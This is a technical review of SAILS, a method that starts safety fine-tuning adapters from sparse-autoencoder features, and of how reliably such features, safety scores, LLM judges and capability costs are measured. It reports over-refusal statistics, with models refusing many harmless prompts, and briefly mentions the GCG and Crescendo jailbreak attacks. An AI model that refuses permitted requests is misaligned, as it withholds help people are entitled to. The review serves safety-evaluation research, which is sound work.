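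For an adapter, the most informative test would use the trained model. A developer could remove one singular direction of BA at a time and measure refusals, answers to harmless requests and fluency, then repeat this with random directions of the same size. If removing a direction labelled "privacy" changed answers about private data and little else, the label would have passed a test that matters for oversight. There is no evidence of this kind for any of the 16 columns in SAILS.

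### Whether SAE features are recoverable and useful

A correct label for a feature has limited value if the feature is partly a product of chance in training. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* points out that training the same SAE twice on the same data can yield different concepts. Dictionaries look fairly stable in some settings, but feature activations often do not. This matters for SAILS because it uses activations to rank its features. A developer could test for this by building the safety subspace from each of two independently trained SAEs and computing the Grassmann distance between the two subspaces. A large distance would mean that the subspace depends on the random seed as well as the model.

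The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues suggests which concepts SAEs are most likely to miss. They generated data from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When every feature was equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent. The other three designs, including the JumpReLU type used in Gemma Scope, recovered far fewer, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. Refusals and ethical warnings are much less common in web text than punctuation or grammar, so an SAE trained on such text may miss some of the concepts that safety training needs.

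Their partly random baselines nearly matched trained SAEs on interpretability, which matters for the columns of B because SAILS builds its subspace from the decoder directions alone. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting vector, so at least 64 per cent of its squared length was random. A feature can therefore have a good label even if its decoder direction is mostly arbitrary. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a related experiment in which SAEs trained on models with randomized weights got similar overall scores in several settings.

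The evidence on the usefulness of SAE features is mixed. In a benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues re-examined, researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. A raw mean difference scored 84.5 and a mean difference over SAE features scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. For classification, SAE features beat simple baselines, but their advantage shrinks considerably against stronger baselines on raw activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues see more promise in exploration, where a researcher does not know in advance which concepts to look for. This suggests that the value of an SAE in safety training comes from its labels rather than from better directions, so testing the labels is especially important.

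### Whether the old dictionary fits the new model

Researchers train an SAE on one version of a model, and fine-tuning then changes the activations that the SAE reads. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) measured the effect on Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. Chopra fine-tuned all the model's weights separately on four tasks, one of which used 2,000 harmful requests to train refusal. He ran the same test examples through the original and fine-tuned models and compared both the raw activations and the feature activations from the original SAE.

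| Layer | Raw activations, safety task | SAE features, safety task |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 |
| 13 | 0.996 | 0.883 |
| 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The figures are cosine similarities, so 1 means no change in direction. The features changed even more on a language-inference task, where their similarity at layer 22 was 0.557, compared with 0.960 for the raw activations. Chopra concludes that stable raw activations hide substantial changes in meaning.

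Part of the contrast comes from the SAE's threshold. In the toy dictionary, the activation (3, 1.2, 1.6) turns on the features "declining a request" at 3 and "personal data" at 2. If training moves the activation to (3, 1.02, 1.36), "personal data" falls to 1.7 and turns off because the threshold is 1.8. The raw activations before and after training have a cosine similarity of 0.997, but the feature lists have a similarity of 0.83, even though the model's representation of personal data has weakened by only 15 per cent. Chopra does not compare the changes with those from random shifts of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the drop in similarity reflects a change in meaning.

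He also looked up the labels of the features that the main directions of change switched on or off most often. At layer 22 of the safety-trained model, none of the ten features fell into the safety category. Four concerned reasoning, three text structure, two code and one an unrelated subject. A developer reading these labels would not have guessed that the training was about refusal. Ten features is a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that safety training works mainly through features with safety labels.

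Chopra's claim that safety training acts mainly on early layers has weaker support. It rests on a count of 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But he took the top ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts only mean that he found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarity scores are evidence against the claim, since they show a larger change at layer 22.

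At layer 7, one direction accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in the change that safety training made, but at layer 22 the leading direction accounted for only 20 per cent. An adapter that writes only in labelled directions at an early layer could likewise cause a change spread across many directions at later layers, which inspecting B would not reveal.

K argues that the original dictionary captures little of what LoRA updates change. He trained adapters of rank 4 to 32 on Gemma-2-9B with general instruction data, subtracted the original activations from the adapted ones, and passed the differences through the Gemma Scope SAEs. The reconstruction error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the size of the difference, so predicting no change would have been more accurate. But the SAEs were trained to reconstruct whole activations, and their decoders add a constant term that should cancel in a difference.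 A fairer test would reconstruct the two activations separately and subtract the results.

He also trained new SAEs on the differences and compared their directions with Gemma Scope's. The new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 with their closest matches, and the two dictionaries' main subspaces lay about 74 degrees apart. The closest of 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would also have a cosine of about 0.07, and random subspaces of the size he used would lie about 77 degrees apart on average. The new directions are therefore barely distinguishable from random ones, perhaps because many had hardly moved from their random starting values. K treats both results as evidence that the adapters use separate features, but he gives the expected cosine for random vectors as roughly zero, which is right for a single pair and not for the closest of many.

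Other comparisons found that SAEs transfer fairly well. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested them on Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words. SAEs trained on the base version worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as that version's own SAEs, except at the deepest layer tested. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) examined models with some weights removed, a different kind of change from fine-tuning. On Gemma 3 1B, the share of variance that the original SAE failed to explain rose from 1.1 to 2.4 per cent after a careful method removed half the weights, and to 7.7 per cent after a cruder one did.

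These results suggest that a base model's dictionary remains a reasonable guide in early and middle layers after modest training, but a poorer one in deep layers. Reconstruction shows only that the dictionary can still describe the activations. A feature can still help with reconstruction after its label has become inaccurate, so a developer has to retest the labels that matter on the trained model. *SharedSAE* (2026) presents a possible shortcut, which attaches a new model to an existing set of labelled features by training only that model's encoder, decoder and biases. The labels carry over unchanged, so they would also need testing on the new model.

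### A practical set of measures

No single number covers all three senses of "interpretable". A developer comparing a constrained adapter with an unconstrained one could report the following.

| Measure | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Every principal angle between the starting and trained B, with the value expected by chance | Whether the adapter still writes in its starting subspace |
| How much of each singular direction of BA lies in the span of a few decoder directions | Whether a short list of labels can describe the update |
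| Precision and recall of those labels on unseen passages, including near misses | Whether the labels predict when the features are active |
| Behaviour after removing one trained direction, compared with a random one | Whether a label predicts an effect on the output |
| Variance that the original SAE fails to explain in the trained model | Whether the dictionary still fits the activations |
| Distance between subspaces built from two separately trained SAEs | Whether the result depends on the SAE's random seed |

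Of these measures, Wang and colleagues report only a summary of the first. The fourth is the closest to what oversight requires, and it needs only the trained adapter and a set of test prompts, not a new SAE.

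## Measuring safety and what it costs elsewhere

After checking how readable a constrained update is, a developer must also measure how the constraint affected safety. Safety scores can improve for the wrong reasons. A model that answers every request with nonsense gives no harmful help, and a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful prompts.

### What the safety measures count

Wang and colleagues use a judge model, Kimi K2, to score the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. A score of 1 is a complete refusal, 2 is a partial refusal that redirects the user to something safe, 3 is an ambiguous response, 4 is partial compliance with caveats, and 5 is full compliance. They report the average score, the safety rate (the share of responses scoring 1 or 2) and the high-risk rate (the share scoring 5).

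The average score and the safety rate can rank two models differently. A model that scores 2 on each of 100 prompts has an average of 2 and a safety rate of 100 per cent. A model that scores 1 on 80 prompts and 5 on the other 20 has a better average, 1.8, but a safety rate of 80 per cent, because it complies fully with those 20 requests.

The main test uses held-out conversations from the same collection as the training data. The test set holds 3,297 conversations, but the judge may have scored only 500 responses per model, since all 60 safety and high-risk rates in the main comparison are multiples of 0.2 percentage points. With 500 responses, a safety rate of 96.8 per cent would have a standard error of about 0.8 points.

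Wang and colleagues test the model on unfamiliar prompts using HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. They report only the average score, so readers cannot tell whether an average of 1.4 comes from many cautious answers or a few fully harmful ones.

They also report attack success for GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. They do not define success, and the figures are hard to reconcile with the other tests. The original Gemma-2-2B complied fully with 42.4 per cent of the red-team conversations and averaged 3.63 on HEx-PHI, but GCG succeeded against it only 32.6 per cent of the time. An attack should make compliance more common, so the GCG test probably uses different prompts or a stricter definition of success.

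Other researchers use "attack success" even for plain requests that involve no attack. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) defines it as the share of harmful prompts whose responses a classifier labels harmful. Figures from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

### Safe answers that make no sense

Wang and colleagues give five responses from a SAILS model to HEx-PHI requests as examples of consistent refusal. Only one is a clear refusal, where the model declines to explain how to hide self-harm scars and asks whether the user wants support. When asked how to smuggle drugs, the model asks about the user's favourite superhero and says it doesn't understand. It responds to a request for racist jokes with a few disconnected sentences. When asked how to build a bomb, it begins to describe how to keep "the device" from getting damaged,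 which Wang and colleagues classify as a change of subject.

The scoring scale has no category for such answers. Most of them can reasonably be called safe because they give the user no harmful help. But they are weak evidence that the model recognized and declined a harmful request, since a model with damaged language ability could produce them too.

Incoherent or repetitive responses can inflate a safety rate considerably, because a judge correctly labels them harmless. *ALIGNBEAM*, a 2026 paper on transferring safety between models during text generation, reports that for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the share of responses judged harmless can exceed the share containing a standard refusal phrase by about 34 percentage points for this reason. Counting refusal phrases can also mislead, because some models apologize and then comply.

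One remedy is to give unusable answers a third label. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 88 of a Llama model's responses to harmful Swahili prompts as safe, 129 as unsafe and 94 as invalid. The safety rate is 28 per cent with the invalid answers counted separately, but would be 59 per cent if they counted as safe.

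A separate fluency score gives more detail, and some research on emergent misalignment already uses one. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) discards every response with a coherence score of 50 or less before counting the misaligned ones. Keeping incoherent responses in the total can hide a problem. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), adding more of a harmful direction eventually lowered the share of responses that were both coherent and misaligned. The share fell because the model had become less fluent, not because it had recovered, and most of the responses that were still coherent were misaligned.

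### How far to trust the judge

To check Kimi K2's scores, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same responses. Krippendorff's α across the five judges was 0.73. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The version used here treats a disagreement between scores of 1 and 5 as worse than one between 1 and 2. Kimi K2's rank correlations with the other judges ranged from 0.71 to 0.81.

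Wang and colleagues conclude that the judges rank responses similarly even if their absolute scores differ. That supports comparisons between very different models, such as SAILS and the original. It is weaker support for comparing two versions of SAILS, where nearly all responses are safe and the result depends on a few borderline cases. Wang and colleagues do not report how many responses the judges scored or which models wrote them. They also report no human check, so a mistake shared by all five judges, such as treating nonsense as a refusal, could go unnoticed.

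Raw agreement between judges can be misleading when unsafe responses are rare. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares a Claude judge with GPT-4o on 250 responses. The two agreed on 95.2 per cent of labels for unsafe compliance, but Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.67. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 85 per cent of labels by chance. A person who labelled 185 responses without seeing the Claude judge's labels agreed with that judge more closely than GPT-4o did, with κ between 0.81 and 0.92 depending on the language.

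Agreement between judges can also be much lower. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three smaller judges were unanimous on only about 22 per cent of roughly 280,000 responses, although these included answers to general knowledge questions as well as safety prompts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognize explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A developer should therefore use the same judge for every version of a model and have a person check a sample from each kind of harm.

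### Over-refusal

Wang and colleagues tested over-refusal on the 250 harmless and 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest. The last column gives the harmonic mean of the share of harmless prompts not refused and the share of unsafe prompts refused.

| Gemma-2-2B | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 62.0% | 65.0% |
| LoRA | 50.0% | 87.0% | 63.5% |
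| SAILS | 23.6% | 93.0% | 83.9% |

SAILS refused 59 harmless prompts and LoRA refused 125, a gap far too large to come from the choice of prompts. This is some of the best evidence for SAILS, because it shows that the higher safety rate did not come from refusing everything. The improvement over the original model is less certain, because it is only 20 prompts, or about two standard errors. The original model also refused almost a third of the harmless prompts, which is strange for a model without safety training. The evaluation may have counted irrelevant or confused answers as refusals.

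The test covers one model and appears to use one training run per method. Wang and colleagues don't report over-refusal or capability for the variant with the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty makes refusals more or less selective.

A single set of harmless prompts may also be too little to measure over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 4.8 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest but 72.4 per cent of a harder set from the OR-Bench benchmark. They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on three ordinary tasks (code, German summaries and science questions) while mixing in examples of refusals and of helpful answers. Attack success fell from 52.1 per cent in the original model to 1.0 per cent, but refusals of the harder harmless prompts rose from 13.0 to 66.4 per cent. On the code task, this model scored 53.2, against 54.1 for a model trained without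 the extra examples. A developer who checked only attack success and task scores would have missed the rise in refusals of harmless prompts.

### Reading safety beside capability

The capability score for SAILS covers five multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and reading. If it is a simple average of accuracy, guessing would score about 0.35, because two of the tests offer two options and the other three usually offer four. On Gemma-2-2B, SAILS scored 0.366 and LoRA 0.362, both close to that level. The original model scored only 0.431, so its score could not fall much before reaching the level of guessing.

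The results for Llama-3.1-8B are more informative. The original model scored 0.674, SAILS 0.670 and LoRA 0.652, while full fine-tuning fell to 0.339. Wang and colleagues say SAILS loses little compared with the original models, although they caution in a table note that those scores are not directly comparable.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should choose training settings by performance on a real task and then measure safety. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, which already refused many harmful requests, on five harmless datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested safety with 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources and used Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier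 to label the responses.

They measured coherence by perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is high when GPT-2 finds a text improbable, usually because the text is garbled or unusual. It rose sharply for models trained on multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, because these models also answered safety prompts with a single letter or word. Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, so incoherence made the models look more harmful, whereas it probably made a model look safer in the SAILS examples. GPT-2 perplexity does not measure relevance, so it might be low for a fluent but irrelevant response, such as a question about superheroes.

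They also tested SafeLoRA, a projection method by Hsu and colleagues that aims to preserve safety during ordinary fine-tuning. For each adapted matrix, it takes the difference V between the weights of a safety-trained model and its base model, and forms P = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. After training, SafeLoRA compares the update ΔW with PΔW and replaces ΔW with PΔW if their cosine similarity is at or below a threshold. P is not generally an exact projection because it also rescales each direction, so the replacement can weaken the whole update.

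The table gives accuracy and the percentage of harmful responses after training on Science10k, a set of science questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose the LoRA model and one SafeLoRA model by accuracy, and a second SafeLoRA model by safety.

| Model | LoRA: accuracy / harmful | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 55.4 / 10.8 | 47.4 / 8.3 | 46.3 / 6.0 |
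| Llama-8B | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen-4B | 75.3 / 14.2 | 76.8 / 8.3 | 76.8 / 8.3 |
| Qwen-8B | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

On Qwen-4B, SafeLoRA improved both accuracy and safety. On Qwen-8B it made both worse. The rate of harmful responses rose from 5.7 to 9.7 per cent, and the sample of prompts is unlikely to explain that increase. Even the safest SafeLoRA model was 9.9 points less accurate than LoRA and gave harmful responses slightly more often, though that small difference in harm could be due to chance.

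The fairest comparison is between models chosen by the same rule. When both models were chosen by accuracy, SafeLoRA produced harmful responses more often than LoRA in 5 of the 16 combinations of model and task, though one of these differences was only 0.03 points. The safest SafeLoRA model has an advantage because the researchers picked it from 20 versions using the same prompts that measured its safety.

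Some of the largest reductions in harmful responses may reflect restored fluency rather than improved safety. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 48.7 per cent of Qwen-4B's responses were harmful with LoRA and 5.8 per cent with the most accurate SafeLoRA model. Fluency probably accounts for much of this difference, since SafeLoRA also led to fewer single-letter answers.

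Results elsewhere vary just as much. *CSULoRA* (2026) reports that SafeLoRA left attack success at 62.1 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B but cut it from 48.9 to 4.0 per cent on Gemma-3-4B. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that SafeLoRA reduced attack success on Llama-3-8B from 38.3 to 20.3 per cent but raised refusals of the harder harmless prompts from 11.1 to 43.7 per cent. Before fine-tuning, the two rates were 5.8 and 72.4 per cent. SafeLoRA moved both about halfway back to those values, which suggests that it partly undid the fine-tuning.

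### How much a safety score varies by chance

Two runs of the same method can give quite different safety scores. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested 150 fine-tuned versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on 440 harmful requests. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the Llama model fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another.

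Scores also varied across repeated tests of a single model, and varied more after fine-tuning than before. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

Harmless training data was making those models less safe, so their scores may vary more than those of a model trained to refuse. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide a closer comparison, since some of their training included refusals. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of attack success was between 0.5 and 2.5 points, depending on the method. Variation of this size still matters for the SAILS penalty, which changed the safety rate by 1.6 points.

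In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sampled 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from four models, using four temperatures and five seeds. A judge labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable word, 5 to 12 per cent of prompts changed label, partly because of rounding differences on the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. Larsen recommends sampling one response per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, but he suspects this was because the responses had become less coherent.

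### What a fair comparison should report

To measure how much a constraint reduces performance, a developer should train the constrained and unconstrained versions on the same data with the same number of updates. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado gave ordinary fine-tuning the same batching and number of updates as their other methods, average attack success changed by up to 3.3 points. The developer should also train each version with several seeds, such as the five that Fraser and colleagues used, and report the result for every seed. Settings such as the rank should be chosen using prompts that are not in the final test.

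Both versions should answer the same prompts, because the strength of the evidence for a difference depends on how many failures they share. Suppose one version gives 20 unsafe responses to 500 prompts and the other gives 30. If the second fails on the same 20 prompts and 10 more, an exact paired test gives a p-value of about 0.002. If they share only five failures, the p-value is about 0.15. This test compares only two trained models, so it does not replace training with additional seeds.

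Missing answers need to be counted separately from refusals. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, where they also report how often a model gives a final answer. When they turned on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-4B, the rate of unsafe answers rose by 2.5 points, or by 3.2 points on only the prompts that the model answered both with and without reasoning.

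The developer should report the safety rate alongside the share of harmful prompts that received a fluent, relevant refusal. The developer also needs to measure over-refusal on at least two sets of harmless prompts, and capability on tasks where the starting model does much better than guessing.

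## Does the constraint cost safety?

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B in four ways, initializing LoRA's B matrix either as usual or in the safety subspace, and training with or without the penalty for leaving that subspace. This ablation is the most direct evidence on whether an interpretable constraint makes a model less safe.

| Start of B | Penalty | Safe | High-risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
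| Ordinary LoRA | No | 87.6% | 8.4% | 1.56 |
| Ordinary LoRA | Yes | 90.4% | 6.2% | 1.42 |
| Safety subspace | No | 96.8% | 2.6% | 1.17 |
| Safety subspace | Yes | 95.2% | 3.8% | 1.24 |

The penalty raised the safety rate by 2.8 points when fine-tuning began from the ordinary starting point, but lowered it by 1.6 points when fine-tuning began from the safety subspace. The other two measures moved in the same directions, but this adds little evidence because all three come from the same responses.

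A plausible explanation for the change of sign is that the penalty's formula contains the directions of the safety subspace, which gives an ordinary adapter information about the SAE features that it would otherwise lack. An adapter that starts in the subspace already has this information, so the penalty mainly restricts it. The first comparison would then reflect the benefit of using the features, and the second the loss in safety from staying close to them.

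The most constrained version scored 95.2 per cent for safety, 7.6 points higher than ordinary LoRA but 1.6 points lower than the safety subspace without the penalty. Adding the penalty to the subspace therefore raises the share of responses that are not safe from 3.2 to 4.8 per cent, an increase of half.

### How much of the gap could be chance

The strength of the evidence for this loss depends on how many responses the judge scored. Like the rates in the main comparison, all eight percentages in the ablation suggest that the judge scored 500 responses instead of the full 3,297. The figure of 500 is inferred, and the 91.5 per cent reported at rank 4 does not fit it.

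With 500 responses, the initialization-only model gave 16 that were not safe, and the model with both the start and the penalty gave 24. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.968 × 0.032/500 + 0.952 × 0.048/500),

or about 1.24 points. The gap is therefore about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the cost of the penalty runs from −0.8 to 4.0 points. A cost of 4 points would more than double the share of responses that are not safe, so the data do not show that the penalty is harmless either. If the judge scored all 3,297 conversations, the gap would be about 3.3 standard errors, too large to attribute to the choice of prompts.

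Wang and colleagues publish only the totals. Scores for individual prompts would allow a sharper test, assuming both models answered the same 500 prompts. If the 16 prompts the first model failed were all among the 24 the second failed, an exact paired test would give a p-value of about 0.008. If the two models failed entirely different prompts, the p-value would be about 0.27.

With 500 responses, the penalty's benefit when training begins from the ordinary start is just as uncertain, at 1.4 standard errors. The interpretable start had a much clearer effect, adding 9.2 points without the penalty (5.5 standard errors) and 4.8 points with it (2.9 standard errors).

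These calculations leave out variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues give no seeds for the ablation, and each row appears to come from one run. If safety rates vary across seeds as much as attack success did for Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.5 points even if the penalty had no effect. For a gap of 1.6 points to be at least two standard errors, a developer would need about four runs of each version if the standard deviation across seeds were 1 point, and about 20 if it were 2.5 points.

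The apparent choice of settings on the test set could also exaggerate the lead of initialization-only.

### The comparison across three models

Wang and colleagues used the initialization-only method for their main comparison, which covers all three models. Three of the competing methods help isolate what the SAE contributes. PiSSA starts the adapter from the main singular vectors of the original weights, and O-LoRA uses a QR decomposition to start it with perpendicular columns, so neither uses information about safety. RepBend does use safety information, but without an SAE, by training a LoRA adapter with a loss based on differences between activations. Wang and colleagues' earlier preprint included none of these three methods.

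Each cell in the table gives the safety rate in per cent, followed by the capability score.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.8 / 0.431 | 57.6 / 0.411 | 62.0 / 0.674 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 88.0 / 0.392 | 94.2 / 0.390 | 90.6 / 0.545 |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.2 / 0.321 | 92.2 / 0.313 | 92.8 / 0.339 |
| LoRA | 87.6 / 0.362 | 92.4 / 0.350 | 92.0 / 0.652 |
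| RepBend | 93.4 / 0.333 | 93.0 / 0.356 | 90.2 / 0.650 |
| PiSSA | 90.2 / 0.410 | 88.8 / 0.350 | 90.2 / 0.655 |
| O-LoRA | 91.0 / 0.376 | 89.0 / 0.372 | 90.8 / 0.655 |
| SAILS, initialization-only | 96.8 / 0.366 | 99.6 / 0.404 | 99.2 / 0.670 |
| Developer's instruction-tuned model | 94.6 / 0.495 | 98.2 / 0.570 | 97.8 / 0.685 |

SAILS had the highest safety rate of the fine-tuning methods on all three models, leading the next best by 3.4, 6.6 and 6.4 points. It also did best among them on the unfamiliar HEx-PHI prompts and against the GCG attack. Because its lead was consistent, sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

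The results for PiSSA and O-LoRA are evidence against another explanation, that any structured, non-zero initialization would work as well as that of SAILS. Both methods beat ordinary LoRA on Gemma-2-2B but did worse than it on the two larger models. This evidence is not conclusive, because their columns may differ from those of SAILS in size as well as direction.

RepBend is a less useful control. Wang and colleagues say its lower score on Gemma-2-2B supports their theory that methods working with raw activations recover only part of the safety subspace. But RepBend changes the training loss and SAILS changes the starting point, so their scores could differ even if both methods used equally good information about safety.

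Some of SAILS's lead may also come from weak baselines. On Gemma-2-9B, putting safety instructions in the prompt produced a rate of 94.2 per cent without any training, which beat every fine-tuning method except SAILS. One would expect training on 11,500 examples to do better. Wang and colleagues list a single learning rate for all the adapter methods, which may suit some of them better than others. In ordinary LoRA, B starts at zero, so A receives no gradient on the first step and the adapter learns slowly at first. SAILS does not have this problem. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method would show how much of SAILS's lead remains.

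SAILS and the instruction-tuned models scored similarly on safety. SAILS led by 1.4 to 2.2 points on the main test, but the test conversations come from the same collection as its training data. On HEx-PHI, the instruction-tuned Gemma models had slightly lower (better) average scores than SAILS (1.02 against 1.08, and 1.00 against 1.01), while SAILS was better on Llama (1.03 against 1.16). At least one figure for the instruction-tuned Llama must be wrong, because its safe and high-risk shares add up to 100.4 per cent.

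SAILS does not appear to lose capability in exchange for safety. Its capability scores were slightly higher than LoRA's on every model, although PiSSA scored clearly higher than SAILS on Gemma-2-2B. The original nine-billion-parameter Gemma model scored lower than the two-billion-parameter one, which is another reason to give more weight to the Llama results.

These results support an interpretable starting point, but they don't test a strict constraint, because B was free to leave the safety subspace and moved far from it. Wang and colleagues must have trained penalized versions of all three models, since they report subspace drift for each, but they give safety scores for the penalized version only of Gemma-2-2B. Scores for the two larger models would be informative. Those models already reached 99.6 and 99.2 per cent without the penalty, so it could hardly improve them, but a large drop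 in safety would be easy to see.

### The missing controls

The first missing control is an adapter initialized from 16 raw activation differences. If it reached the same safety rate, the SAE would add labels but no safety. The test is not very sensitive, though, because training can correct for worse starting directions and leave both adapters equally safe.

Freezing B removes this opportunity. A developer could freeze the SAE-based columns in one adapter, raw differences in a second and random perpendicular columns in a third, and train only A in each. All three adapters would have the same number of trainable parameters, so any reliable difference would come from the directions. Comparing the frozen SAE columns with the same columns left trainable would show whether the constraint reduces safety, and by how much.

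The third gap is the lack of results across a range of λ, the strength of the penalty. The ablation covers only one value of λ, which the paper does not report. If staying near the readable directions reduces safety, the safety rate should fall as λ increases and drift decreases. If safety stays level over a wide range of λ and drops only when the penalty becomes very strong, a developer could keep B close to its initial value without reducing safety.

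These experiments are feasible. Each of the three kinds of start would be trained in five ways (without a penalty, with each of three values of λ, and with B frozen), making 15 versions. Five seeds for each would require 75 runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that one LoRA run on Gemma-2-9B takes about two GPU-hours, so all 75 would take about 150, which is within their estimate for a single RLHF run.

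### Steering refusal through one feature

Without those controls, evidence on the drawbacks of using readable features has to come from other kinds of experiment. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) raised the activation of a single feature in Phi-3 Mini without changing any weights. Phi-3 Mini is a small Microsoft model that already had safety training.

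To find the feature, the researchers used a single prompt asking the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and recorded which SAE features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They then set candidate features to a high value while the model answered 250 other prompts, and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently. In the main tests, they held this feature at 10 or 12 throughout, regardless of the request.

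They compared this with a system prompt about safety and with attention steering, which makes some of the model's attention heads put more weight on that prompt. The refusal rates below are for WildGuard, a collection that includes prompts disguised to mislead the model.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
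| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The feature made the model refuse far more unsafe prompts. It also reduced the average success rate of Crescendo, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns, from 55.9 to 32.6 per cent at the higher setting. But the model also refused many more safe prompts and lost much of its ability in mathematics and general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in its benchmark answers, so over-refusal does not explain the lower accuracy.

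Raising a feature connected with Western philosophy instead reduced accuracy by a similar amount or more, so the damage was not specific to safety. In a repeat of the refusal experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 59.8 to 80.0 per cent and MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0 to 59.1 per cent.

These results show that a readable feature can have large side effects, but not that readable features are worse than other means of control. The experiment included no unlabelled direction of equal strength for comparison. The nearest substitute is attention steering, which produced about as many refusals of unsafe prompts as the feature at 10, but more over-refusal and slightly larger losses on both benchmarks. So much of the damage may come from forcing a change on every input. A trained adapter can limit this damage because A can learn to make little change on ordinary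 requests.

### Readable features and unlabelled directions

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of direction in *AxBench*, using the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features at each of four layers, two in each model. For each concept, they generated 72 training examples that contained it and 72 that did not. They then tested how well each method detected the concept in new text and how well it made the model include the concept in answers to unrelated instructions.

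In the steering test, a judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, and a method cannot do well by repeating the concept and ignoring the question. The detection figures below are the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

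| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Raw mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The raw mean difference steered better than the labelled SAE feature at all four layers and won 58.7 per cent of their direct comparisons. This difference is small compared with the gap between either of them and the trained direction. This suggests that a developer may lose more by fixing a direction in advance than by choosing an interpretable one. Training does not guarantee a good result, however, as a simpler trained vector scored only 0.026.

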